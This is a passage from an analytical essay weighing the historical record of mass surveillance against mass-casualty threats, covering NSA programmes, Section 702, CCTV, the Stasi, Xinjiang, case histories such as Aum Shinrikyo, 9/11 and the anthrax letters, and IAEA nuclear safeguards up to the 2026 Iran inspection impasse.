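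Some officials compared the programme to a burglar alarm or fire insurance, which is worth having even if nothing has happened yet. The board was unconvinced, partly because the programme had given no warning of several attempted attacks during those years. But seven years is a short trial for very rare events. A programme that uncovered one plot a year on average would have less than a one-in-1,000 chance of finding none in that time, while one that uncovered a plot every ten years would have about an even chance. The record rules out a programme that often finds plots, but this one might still have found a very important plot eventually.

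Congress ended bulk collection in 2015 and replaced it with a narrower system, in which telephone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those connected to approved numbers. The NSA still received 434 million records in 2018, including duplicates, covering more than 19 million telephone numbers, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

From 2015 to 2019 the NSA's new system produced 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI new information. One led agents to check a person and take no further action, and the other led to a foreign intelligence investigation involving a number the authorities already knew (Setzer, 2020, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call*). The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019 because of problems complying with the rules. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board attributed part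 of the low yield to changes in technology since the original programme began; a surveillance system built around one way of communicating loses value when people start using another.

### How investigators found the terrorists they caught

New America, a research organization in Washington, examined what had started the investigations of 225 people charged in the United States with terrorism linked to or inspired by al-Qaeda. Most began with informants, tips from local communities or targeted intelligence work. The bulk telephone records helped start at most 1.8 per cent, or four people's cases. Surveillance of foreigners abroad under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act played a role in 4.4 per cent, and NSA surveillance under an unidentified authority in 1.3 per cent.

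Public records did not show how the investigations of 62 people, or 28 per cent, began. If NSA surveillance had started all of these investigations, its share would rise from 7.5 to about 35 per cent. That is very unlikely, but the records do not rule it out.

Wittes (2014), in *A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report*, considered the study fatally flawed. He thought criminal cases against Americans were a poor place to look for the NSA's successes, because it is a foreign intelligence agency. An operation that breaks up a plot abroad may never lead to an American trial. When one does, prosecutors usually avoid revealing the NSA's part in it. Information can also help long after an investigation has begun. Of the 105 incidents behind the 225 cases, 24 took place before 2006, when the law first authorized the telephone programme in its later form.

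These are good objections to using the study to judge Section 702, whose targets must be foreigners abroad. They are a weaker defence of the telephone programme, which was meant to find connections inside the United States. The oversight board also judged that programme nearly useless after reading the classified files.

The study's 225 people are all ones the authorities found out about, which also limits what it can show about any programme. It shows which methods led investigators to the people they caught, but not what share of all plotters they caught.

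### Targeted surveillance under Section 702

Section 702 has a much better record. It allows the NSA to collect the emails, calls and other communications of particular foreigners outside the United States. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had criticised the telephone programme, but its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014), published six months later, was far more favourable. The board reviewed about 20 cases in which the data had supported an existing investigation and, The Washington Times (2014) reported, about 30 in which it had first led to unknown terrorists or plots. SecurityWeek reported a rough count of well over 100 arrests. About 15 of the cases had some connection to the United States, and about 40 concerned people and plots abroad.

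The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) adds newer examples, including a planned attack on a concert in Europe that foreign police prevented by arresting the plotters. In 2025 the programme targeted about 350,000 people, fewer than one in 20,000 worldwide.

Comparing Section 702 with the telephone programme isn't quite a fair test of whether watching a few people closely works better than watching everyone, because Section 702 collects what people say and the telephone programme collected only whom they called. The High-tech Panopticon would record both, for everybody. But Section 702 also depends on analysts having a reason to choose each target, so its 350,000 targets would not include an attacker who has never given anyone a reason.

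Claims that Section 702 works rest mostly on examples the agencies supplied. Lawfare reported that a majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board complained in 2023 that the agencies had no comprehensive way to assess the programme's effectiveness. The Brennan Center, which wants tighter limits on the programme, quotes the board's finding that the FBI struggled to show that searching the data for information about Americans had unique value in criminal investigations.

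Staff wrote the 2026 report without a vote by a full board. The board normally has five members and needs three to conduct oversight business, but at the time it had one. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes the resulting questions about independence. The staff report notes that FBI searches for Americans in the data fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, and warns that agents who are afraid to search might miss a threat. That may be true, but without a count of missed threats, nobody can say whether the 87 per cent fall made any difference, or work out *r* for the programme.

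### Cameras in public places

Research on street cameras is stronger in one respect, because many studies compare watched places with similar unwatched ones. A 2019 systematic review by Eric Piza and colleagues combined 76 evaluations from 40 years of this research. Crime fell by about 13 per cent in areas with cameras compared with the control areas. Cameras worked best in car parks. They also did better when operators actively watched the screens, and when they were combined with other measures such as improved lighting.

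The review found significant reductions in vehicle and property crime but none in violent crime. That pattern fits deterrence, because a car thief can choose another car or another day, while someone in a drunken fight is unlikely to think about the camera, and someone intent on mass murder may not care about it.

Even if the whole 13 per cent had come from police stopping crimes in progress, *r* would be only 0.13. In the earlier example of 8,000 attempts with easy nukes, that would leave about 7,000 explosions. Ordinary cameras were never meant to stop nearly every crime, and they also help police in ways a crime rate does not reflect, mainly by helping to identify offenders afterwards.

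### East Germany

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 and between 170,000 and 190,000 informers, in a country of just over 16 million people. That was one staff member for every 180 people, a slightly higher ratio than the one per 200 estimated earlier for the High-tech Panopticon. The informers were neighbours, colleagues and sometimes relatives, so they heard things a street camera would miss.

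For most of East Germany's existence, organized opposition remained small and recorded crime was very low. In the late 1980s, police recorded roughly 700 offences a year per 100,000 people, about a tenth of the West German figure. Much of that gap had little to do with surveillance. The authorities handled many petty offences without counting them in the criminal statistics, and they had political reasons to report success. East Germans also had fewer cars and less property worth stealing, and the closed border kept out most of the drug trade.

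Escapes across the border are more informative, because both the state and the people trying to leave took them very seriously. Roughly 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and the building of the Berlin Wall in 1961, or more than 200,000 a year. By commonly cited estimates, more than 100,000 people tried to cross the fortified border over the next 27 years, and about 40,000 succeeded, or about 1,500 a year. This was a fall of over 99 per cent, though some people still left by other routes.

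Yet the state stopped only about 60 per cent of those who tried. Nearly all of the drop came from people who did not try because the Wall made escaping so dangerous. The estimates are rough, and many of the successful escapes came in the early years, before the barriers were complete. But a police state with informers everywhere, armed guards and a known line to defend still fell far short of the 98.75 per cent needed in the easy-nukes example.

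The Stasi could bring formidable resources to investigating a crime. In 1981, a boy's body was found in a suitcase beside a railway line, along with some completed crossword puzzles. Investigators compared the handwriting in the puzzles with more than half a million samples and found the killer after about ten months. But an investigation like this begins only after the crime, so it could not have stopped a pandemic.

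The Stasi also could not always stop the threats it knew about. Its officers had informers inside the opposition groups of 1989 and reported at length on public discontent. When some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October, the security forces did not try to stop them. Political leaders were no longer willing to use force on that scale, and more surveillance could not have changed that. A lone bomber, once noticed, would be much easier to stop than a crowd of that size.

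### China

China has added cameras, face recognition and large databases to the older methods. Industry estimates put the number of cameras in the hundreds of millions. China's official homicide rate is well below one per 100,000. Homicides are harder to hide than thefts, so this figure probably reflects a real difference from more violent countries, but local police have had career reasons to record fewer crimes, and independent researchers have little opportunity to check. Strict gun control also contributes to the low rate. Mass killings still happen. In November 2024, a man killed 35 people in Zhuhai by driving a car into a crowd, an attack that required no materials a camera could have flagged as dangerous.

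There is better evidence that face recognition suppresses protest. Martin Beraja and colleagues, in *AI-tocracy* (2023), found that local governments in China bought more of it after unrest. Where they had bought more, conditions that usually lead to protests led to fewer of them. Cameras and fear should both work well against protesters, because they have to gather in public and many have families or jobs to lose. Both should work much less well against someone assembling a weapon alone at home.

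Xinjiang, the far western region where most of China's Uyghurs live, has had the most intensive surveillance of all. After a series of deadly attacks, the government added checkpoints, phone inspections and a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines records on individuals and flags people for investigation. The Chinese government has said that no terrorist attack took place there after December 2016.

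If that is accurate, it is the strongest result from any of these systems, though outsiders cannot easily verify it. Surveillance alone also can't be credited with it, because the state interned people on a huge scale at the same time. According to a leaked government bulletin, published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps for "education and training" and formally detained 706.

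About ten million people live in that area. At the base rate assumed earlier, even if the list included every would-be mass killer there, it would contain more than 2,400 other people for each one. The system flagged people for things like religious practice and contacts abroad, so the numbers don't measure how well it recognized plots. They suggest that a government can suppress attacks without solving the problem of false alarms if it is willing to lock up everyone on the list. With easy nukes, this approach would still fail to stop anyone the list left out.

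### What machine analysis might change

Supporters of stronger surveillance can fairly answer most of this evidence by pointing out that none of these systems had the coverage or the machine analysis that Bostrom imagines. The Stasi worked with paper files and had to pay people to read them, prison guards cannot see into every cell, and the NSA's telephone programme collected no conversations. A later system might therefore do better.

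Recent policing gives this reply some support. London's Metropolitan Police uses live face recognition, which compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of people the police want to find. For the year to September 2025, the force reported 962 arrests and ten false alerts from more than three million faces. That is about one false alert per 300,000 faces, a far lower rate than the 0.1 per cent in the worked case. These are the force's own figures, and they leave out any wanted people who walked past without causing an alert.

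Forecasts of crimes by unknown people have done much worse. In 2023 the news organization The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that a commercial system had made in 2018 for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. The software used past crime reports and no video, so a newer system that could interpret video might do far better. But no published trial has yet shown such a system detecting an unknown person's preparations for a rare attack with anything close to the required reliability.

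Machine analysis would help most where people miss something or have no time to look, which is common in understaffed prisons. It would have helped much less in the Moalin case, where agents had the telephone number and waited two months, or in Leipzig, where officials knew of the danger and did not act. A Panopticon would need to improve the police response as well as the surveillance.

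## Case histories of people who sought mass death

Investigators have worked out what other people knew before several attempts at mass killing by individuals and groups. A plot can go ahead because nobody notices it, because people misread the signs, because someone understands the danger but does nothing, or because the authorities act too late. More cameras help mainly with the first problem.

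### Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and sending about 6,000 to hospital. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, later led a team that interviewed members in prison, some of them on death row. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) presents the first results, and *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the Japanese text of the second edition, adds further interviews. The prison allowed interviews of an hour at most, without recording, and the head of the biological weapons programme never spoke to the team, so the inside account has gaps.

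Aum began as a yoga school in 1984. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, soon predicted an apocalypse. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* recounts that Asahara first taught that his followers could prevent it, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. Before acting on his plans for destruction, he tried to win control of Japan through elections, reasoning that failure would be a divine sign to go ahead. In February 1990 he and 24 others stood for parliament, and he received 1,783 of about 500,000 votes. Within months the cult was driving trucks around Tokyo and two American naval bases, spraying what it believed was a deadly toxin. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice the attacks.

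By then Aum had already killed several people. When a follower drowned by accident in 1988, its leaders secretly burned the body, because a scandal might have spoiled their application for legal status as a religion. A few months later they strangled one of the drowned man's friends, who wanted to leave the group. In November 1989 they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. Relatives found an Aum badge in the Sakamotos' flat. The police took 16 days to come looking for Asahara, who had left for Germany.

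Ordinary people repeatedly noticed signs of trouble at Aum before the subway attack. From 1989, parents complained that the cult was kidnapping and beating recruits. In the summer of 1993, about 100 residents of a Tokyo district complained of foul fumes from an Aum building, where members were releasing anthrax bacteria that turned out to be harmless. Police took samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack, nearly two years later. Lawyers opposed to Aum say they told police near Tokyo in April 1994 that Asahara had been talking about sarin in his sermons.

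Two months later the cult used sarin in the city of Matsumoto to attack three judges who were about to rule in a fraud case against it. Seven people died. Suspicion fell first on an innocent local man who kept chemicals at home. In July, residents near Aum's main compound reported a strange smell that seemed to have killed plants. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) records that police went there, were refused entry and did not pursue the matter. By November, tests on soil from the area had found a chemical trace of sarin. In January 1995 an American analyst, Kyle Olson, judged that unnamed terrorists had used Matsumoto as a rehearsal and would strike the Tokyo subway next.

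The police had plenty of information but were reluctant to use it, for several reasons. Aum had won legal recognition as a religion in August 1989, after repeatedly protesting to officials and threatening to sue the governor of Tokyo, and that recognition gave it some legal protection from the state. VICE notes that police stayed away from religious groups in any case. Regional forces also shared information poorly. When an innkeeper's family begged for help after Aum members drugged and abducted him, the police declined to act because one of the abductors was his daughter. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that each unpunished crime made Asahara bolder. The agencies pooled their information only after the subway attack, and the evidence then quickly pointed to Aum.

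Danzig and colleagues call the policing of Aum plainly lax, but they found that investigations badly disrupted its weapons work even when they were only occasional or expected. In late 1990 police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Aum took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming, dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, and did not revive the biological programme until 1992. After the police visit in July 1994, it destroyed the truck it had used in Matsumoto. The Senate investigators thought that losing this equipment probably affected how Aum carried out the subway attack, and experts told them that a better-prepared attack could easily have killed tens of thousands.

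Advance warning of a police raid can also give a group that already has a working weapon a reason to use it. Senate investigators learned that Aum's leaders planned the subway attack after discovering that police were about to raid them over the kidnapping of a notary. They hoped to disrupt the investigation and gain time. The Los Angeles Times reported that the cult had infiltrated the police, which may be how it knew. More than 2,500 officers began searching Aum's premises on 22 March, two days after the attack, according to Kokugakuin University's *Religion in Modern Asia Newsletter*.

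Closer surveillance would very probably have stopped Aum. About a dozen senior members carried out the crimes themselves over six years, and recordings of their planning meetings would have caught Asahara ordering murders. But a detective who followed up the badge, the fumes or the sermons might also have stopped the group. Danzig's team nevertheless warns against judging the police entirely by hindsight. Even years later, with the culprits talking, the team struggled to establish what Aum had intended and what it could do, and an outsider at the time would have found it far harder. CNAS (2011), the think tank that published the study, quotes the columnist David Ignatius comparing the problem to Russian roulette, because many extremist groups turn out to be harmless and a few do not.

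### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI first concentrated on Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had worked at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The Attorney General publicly called him a "person of interest". Hatfill had nothing to do with the attacks, and in 2008 the government settled his lawsuit for $5.8 million.

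By then investigators had turned to Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at the same laboratory who held a security clearance and had helped the FBI examine the evidence. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In 2010 the Justice Department closed the case and named him the sole culprit. It relied on a genetic match between the spores and a flask in his care, unexplained late nights in his laboratory, and his mental state and behaviour.

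No court tested this conclusion, and there are serious doubts about it. A National Research Council committee reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized the statistical basis of the genetic work in 2014. In a civil suit, Justice Department lawyers first wrote that Ivins's laboratory lacked the equipment to produce the powder, then corrected the filing. Senator Patrick Leahy, who was sent one of the letters, said he did not believe that Ivins could have acted alone. The circumstantial case is substantial, but the FBI had already been confident about the wrong man, and more than a hundred other people had access to material from the flask.

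If Ivins sent the anthrax letters, people had seen warning signs. A panel of behavioural experts, whose chairman had long advised the FBI, reviewed his psychiatric records and concluded in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him from holding a clearance. In 2000 he had told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman. He had consented to the release of his records, so the Army could have obtained them, but nobody had read them. Cameras would have been less useful than the records, because footage of a specialist working late with anthrax in an anthrax laboratory can't show whether he is doing his job or preparing an attack.

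The sender also may not have wanted mass death. The letters either told readers to take antibiotics or warned them about the anthrax, and the FBI theorized that Ivins hoped to revive interest in a vaccine he worked on. Someone with that motive might not have wanted to start a pandemic.

### The September 2001 attacks

The hijackers who killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001 included two men whom American intelligence already knew. The 9/11 Commission Report (2004) describes how the CIA followed Khalid al-Mihdhar to a meeting of al-Qaeda members in Malaysia in January 2000 and learned that he had a US visa. In March the CIA learned that his companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody put either man on a watchlist until late August 2001. The FBI then gave the search to one inexperienced agent, marked it as routine, and allowed him 30 days. A congressional inquiry found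 that the two had earlier rented rooms in San Diego from an FBI informant, who did not know what they were planning.

Other offices had other relevant information. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned headquarters that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In August, a flight school in Minnesota reported a student named Zacarias Moussaoui, and immigration officers detained him. An FBI supervisor in Minneapolis told headquarters that he was trying to stop someone from flying an airliner into the World Trade Center. Headquarters judged the evidence too weak to seek a warrant to search Moussaoui's laptop.

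Officials knew about al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi before the 9/11 attacks but acted too late. The 9/11 Commission thought that detaining the two men could have stopped the plot, though it could not be sure. Many other officials saw part of the plot, but nobody understood the whole. Collecting more information would not have solved either problem and might have made the plot harder to piece together. The relevant reports look more conspicuous in hindsight than they did among thousands of others, most of which led nowhere.

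### Cologne and Christchurch

In June 2018, German police arrested a Tunisian man in Cologne who had been making the poison ricin in his flat. In 2020, a Düsseldorf court sentenced him to ten years in prison for preparing an Islamist attack, and it later convicted his wife of helping him. The first lead reportedly came from a foreign intelligence service that had noticed his unusual online purchases. Police caught him because he needed an ingredient that few people buy in quantity, and because somebody followed up the lead before he had finished.

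The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 gave the authorities almost no sign of his plans. A Royal Commission reported in 2020 that police had handled his firearms licence badly, but that no public agency could plausibly have detected his preparations except by chance. The only clear warning was an email he sent to Parliament and others about eight minutes before he began shooting. He lived alone, had few friends, and practised with guns he was licensed to own. The High-tech Panopticon would have added more in this case than in any of the others, because its wearable cameras would have recorded him writing at length about his intentions before the attack.

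| Case | What others knew beforehand | Where prevention failed |
|---|---|---|
| Aum's toxin releases, 1990 | Nothing about the releases | Not seen |
| Aum's anthrax release, 1993 | Complaints about fumes, untested police samples | Seen but not understood |
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | Soil traces, a kidnapping, one accurate forecast | Acted on too late |
| September 2001 | Two known suspects, warnings about flying schools | Seen but not understood; acted on too late |
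| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Psychiatric records, if Ivins was responsible | Seen but not understood |
| Cologne, 2018 | Suspicious purchases | Police stopped it |
| Christchurch, 2019 | An email eight minutes before | Not seen |

Several of the worst attackers in the table were already known to someone who could have intervened. The table can't show what share of all plots leave signs, however, because these are famous cases. Inquiries tend to have searched such cases for missed clues, and an inquiry with years to look will usually find some.

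### Attackers who told someone

In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 lone-actor terrorists in the United States and Europe who had carried out attacks or been convicted of planning them. Other people knew about the offender's grievance in 82 per cent of cases and about his commitment to an extremist ideology in 79 per cent. In 64 per cent, he had told friends or relatives that he intended to do something violent.

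Studies of mass shooters find somewhat lower figures. The FBI examined 63 "active shooters" who attacked between 2000 and 2013, and reported in 2018 that 56 per cent had revealed to a third party that they intended to commit violence. Among shooters under 18 the figure was 88 per cent. Jillian Peterson and colleagues (2021) studied 170 people who had carried out mass public shootings in the United States since 1966 and found that nearly half had communicated their plans. The studies define disclosure differently, and some disclosures will be missing because all the studies depend on what journalists or investigators found out afterwards.

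A relative or workmate can therefore learn something that no official knows, without watching anybody else. In the FBI's cases, people who noticed worrying behaviour most often spoke to the person directly, and in only 41 per cent did somebody report it to the police. The FBI chose cases in which the person went on to attack, so this figure doesn't show that reports are useless. In 2021 the US Secret Service studied 67 foiled plots against American schools and found that most were discovered because the plotters had talked about them and others, often schoolmates, had reported what they heard.

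Even if such tips were used perfectly, many attacks would still succeed. Suppose that 64 per cent of attackers tell someone, that everyone they tell goes to the police, and that the police stop every person reported. The interception probability, *r*, is then 0.64, and about 2,900 of the 8,000 attempts assumed earlier would succeed. If only half of the people told reported it and the police stopped half of those reported, *r* would fall to 0.16.

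Reports also produce false alarms, since many people make violent threats and very few carry them out. None of these studies has a comparison group of people who talked about violence and then did nothing, so the police can't use them to judge how seriously to take a remark. Officials sometimes misjudge the danger, as they did with a 17-year-old who killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, England, in July 2024. Police later found that he had also made ricin. Teachers had referred him three times to Prevent, the British programme for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism. A government review in 2025 concluded that Prevent had closed his case too early, partly because officials gave too much weight to his lack of a clear ideology.

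Disclosure may also depend on how difficult the weapon is to build. Gill and his colleagues found that lone attacks were rarely sudden, and weeks or months of preparation give an attacker time to confide in somebody, who then has time to react. An attacker with easy nukes could act the day he decided to. A team working on bio-doom would have a year in which any member could let something slip or lose his nerve. Aum dealt with this danger by killing people who wanted to leave and by confining most of the weapons work to senior members. This secrecy also kept out people whose skills the programme needed.

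### How many people would do it

Very few people have tried to kill on the scale that Bostrom has in mind. Bleek knows of only two non-state actors, Aum and the sender of the 2001 letters, that tried to make and release anthrax or airborne biological weapons. After the subway attack, several public figures predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. When *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisited those forecasts about 25 years after Aum was active, nothing on the predicted scale had happened.

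Attempts at mass killing may be rare because hardly anybody wants mass death. Most violent people want something that requires other people to survive, such as territory, money, fame or a following. Even Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, expected his own members to live through the apocalypse. People who want destruction for its own sake must be far fewer, and they may find it hard to work with others. If so, an easily built weapon might exist for a long time before anyone used it to cause mass death.

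Bostrom argues that people differ so much in character and circumstances that, for any act, however immoral or self-defeating, some fraction of them would choose it. He thinks it "almost follows from the law of large numbers" that hundreds of people would use easy nukes, given a small but appreciable chance that any randomly chosen person would want to.

The argument depends more on how large an "appreciable" chance is than on the law of large numbers. If each person has a one in a million chance of seeking mass death, there are about 8,000 such people, as assumed earlier. At one in a billion there are about eight, and at one in 100 billion there is probably nobody. Human diversity makes a chance of exactly zero implausible, but it gives no reason to prefer one of these figures over another.

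One attack could also inspire others. Senate investigators describe an apparent example in which somebody released an irritating gas around Yokohama station a month after the subway attack, and more than 500 people went to hospital. Police arrested a man who did not belong to Aum. Aum itself shows that a group can make people dangerous, so the share of dangerous people in a population is not fixed. Several of its leaders were science graduates with no known history of violence, and Danzig's team found that they moved from murder to weapons of mass destruction without open resistance. The dozen who carried out the crimes amounted to one Japanese person in ten million, but most of them would probably have hurt nobody if they had never met Asahara.

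The record doesn't settle the matter because almost nobody who might want to destroy a city has been able to. Aum spent millions of dollars on its weapons, but its biological weapons still failed. Daly, Parachini and Rosenau found in *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* that money and even state protection did not guarantee that a terrorist group could obtain nuclear weapons, and that swindlers had fooled sophisticated terrorists looking for material. The people with the strongest motives may also be the least capable. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* suggests that cults are badly suited to such work because a paranoid and fantasy-prone atmosphere does not encourage sound scientific judgement, but this would no longer protect us if a weapon required no such judgement.

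The record of failed attempts is probably also incomplete. Nobody outside Aum knew about its 1990 attacks at the time, and outsiders might never have learned of them if the group had broken up that year. People who would use an easily built weapon but would never attempt a difficult one leave no record.

To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one person in a million would use such a weapon, researchers would need to observe about three million people who had it and find that none of them used it. Only a few people have ever been able to destroy a city. Nearly all of them were leaders or officers in nuclear states, and governments choose and supervise such people carefully.

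Cars and airliners give a rough idea of how often people who control a deadly machine use it to kill many others. More than a billion people can drive, and in the past decade drivers have deliberately killed ten or more people about once a year. Over 50 years of driving, that comes to about one driver in 20 million. Airliners are much more powerful, and in the 30 years to 2019 official investigators attributed at least three crashes to a pilot's deliberate act, in Morocco in 1994, Namibia in 2013 and the French Alps in 2015. Assuming an average of 200,000 airline pilots over that period, that is about one pilot in 67,000, even though pilots had to pass regular medical examinations.

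Applied to the whole world, the drivers' rate gives 400 people and the pilots' rate about 120,000. Bostrom's 8,000 lies between them, but neither rate measures what he is estimating. The first figure may be too low because many people who want to kill a crowd choose a gun or a bomb instead of a car. The second may be too high because the pilots seem mainly to have wanted to die, and someone willing to take 150 passengers with him may not be willing to destroy a city. It also rests on only three crashes, a very small sample. The estimates still matter because they affect how reliable prevention must be. With bio-doom, the share of attempts that a society could miss would be 300 times smaller if it faced 120,000 attempts than if it faced 400.

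## The record of monitoring materials and inspecting states

Few people have ever been able to destroy a city, mainly because so few have had enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium. International inspectors help keep that number small by monitoring the material rather than people. No other kind of monitoring has a better record against weapons of mass destruction. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and a tenth, South Africa, built six and then dismantled them. Inspectors have been less successful with chemical weapons, and there are no inspectors for biological weapons.

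### How nuclear safeguards work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A state first declares its nuclear material and plants and sends the agency the design of each plant. Inspectors visit to confirm that the building matches the design. The operator then keeps accounts of everything that arrives and leaves, and from time to time measures all the material on site to work out whether any is missing:

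material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The result should be zero apart from measurement error. Inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports and measure some of the material themselves. They leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has touched the rest between visits.

They aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity, ideally before a state could turn it into parts for a bomb. In its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the IAEA estimates how long that conversion would take. In the 2001 edition, the IAEA gave the matching goals for detection:

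| Starting material | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

In the first row, a state could finish the parts about three weeks before the goal's deadline for detection. This gap is less alarming because the estimates assume that the state has already built the conversion plant and tested everything else in the bomb, and they leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon.

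According to the 2001 edition, inspectors planned their sampling to give a 90 per cent chance of detection where they wanted a high probability and 20 per cent where a low one was enough. They usually set the false alarm rate at 5 per cent or less. Both detection rates are below the 98.75 per cent that society would need to survive easy nukes and the 99.9999 per cent for bio-doom, but material is easy to check more thoroughly. Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers with one kilogram of plutonium in each. A thief who wants 8 kilograms has to empty at least eight of them. Opening 28 containers at random gives inspectors a 20 per cent chance of finding an empty one, opening 250 gives a 90 per cent chance, and opening about 820 gives a 99.9999 per cent chance. Near-perfect detection therefore takes little more than three times the work of the 90 per cent standard, provided that every opened container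 shows whether the plutonium is there.

False alarms are also manageable. If inspectors tested 1,000 sets of accounts a year at a 5 per cent false alarm rate, they would have about 50 false alarms to investigate, and could settle many of them by measuring again. By comparison, the screening system in the earlier example flagged 8 million innocent people.

Accounting is less exact in plants that process material in bulk. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, its books could be off by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, even if nobody has taken anything. Cameras and more frequent checks matter most at these plants.

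A 90 per cent chance of detection is also more effective against governments than it would be against the apocalyptic residual, because most governments fear being caught. A government that wanted five bombs and took the material in five separate thefts would have a one-in-100,000 chance of escaping detection all five times. If the chance of detecting each theft were 20 per cent, it would have about a one-in-three chance.

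### Iraq's undeclared programme

These probabilities apply only to material that a state has declared. Iraq joined the treaty and accepted inspections at its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Throughout the 1980s, inspectors found the declared material where it should have been, while Iraq spent heavily on a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a rushed project to make a single bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel, hoping to finish before anyone could react. The Gulf War ended both efforts, and inspectors with sweeping new powers from the UN Security Council then uncovered the enrichment programme.

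Iraq's programme is a real example of the hidden flaw considered earlier. Checking a store, however well, will not catch a state producing material somewhere else. In 1993, the agency began Programme 93+2, a reform to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. It led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing agreement. The state then reports on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and inspectors can visit more places at short notice. They can also take environmental samples, since nuclear work tends to leave traces.

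The IAEA's Additional Protocol is voluntary, but about 140 states have brought it into force. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) trace the agency's gradual move from checking individual plants to assessing each state as a whole. By the end of 2019, the IAEA (2020) had drawn up such assessments for 131 states. It still describes the result as "credible" and says it cannot give absolute assurance.

Even when inspectors detect a weapons programme, no one may be able to stop it. In 1992, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors took samples in North Korea that did not match the government's account of how much plutonium it had separated. The government refused them access to two further sites, expelled inspectors in 2002, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors have been absent since 2009, but the agency monitors the programme from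 outside the country and remains ready to return.

### Where inspection in Iran stands

Inspectors had an exact figure for Iran's most dangerous material until the day Israel began bombing. On 12 June 2025, the agency's board found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several sites. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear plants the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. The Iranian news site Tabnak published what it presented as the agency's report of November 2026. According to that text, Iran's president signed a law in July 2025 suspending cooperation with the agency, and the two sides agreed in Cairo in September on how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November.

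A year later, inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The agency last calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The agency aims to detect the loss of such material within a month, but nobody outside Iran has verified the stock for 17 months.

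Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They were due to visit it the next day. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know the plant's exact location.

None of this shows that Iran is building a bomb. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October 2026 that it had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged plants. But Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency can no longer conclude that Iran has not diverted material, and that its board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, the first such referral in 20 years.

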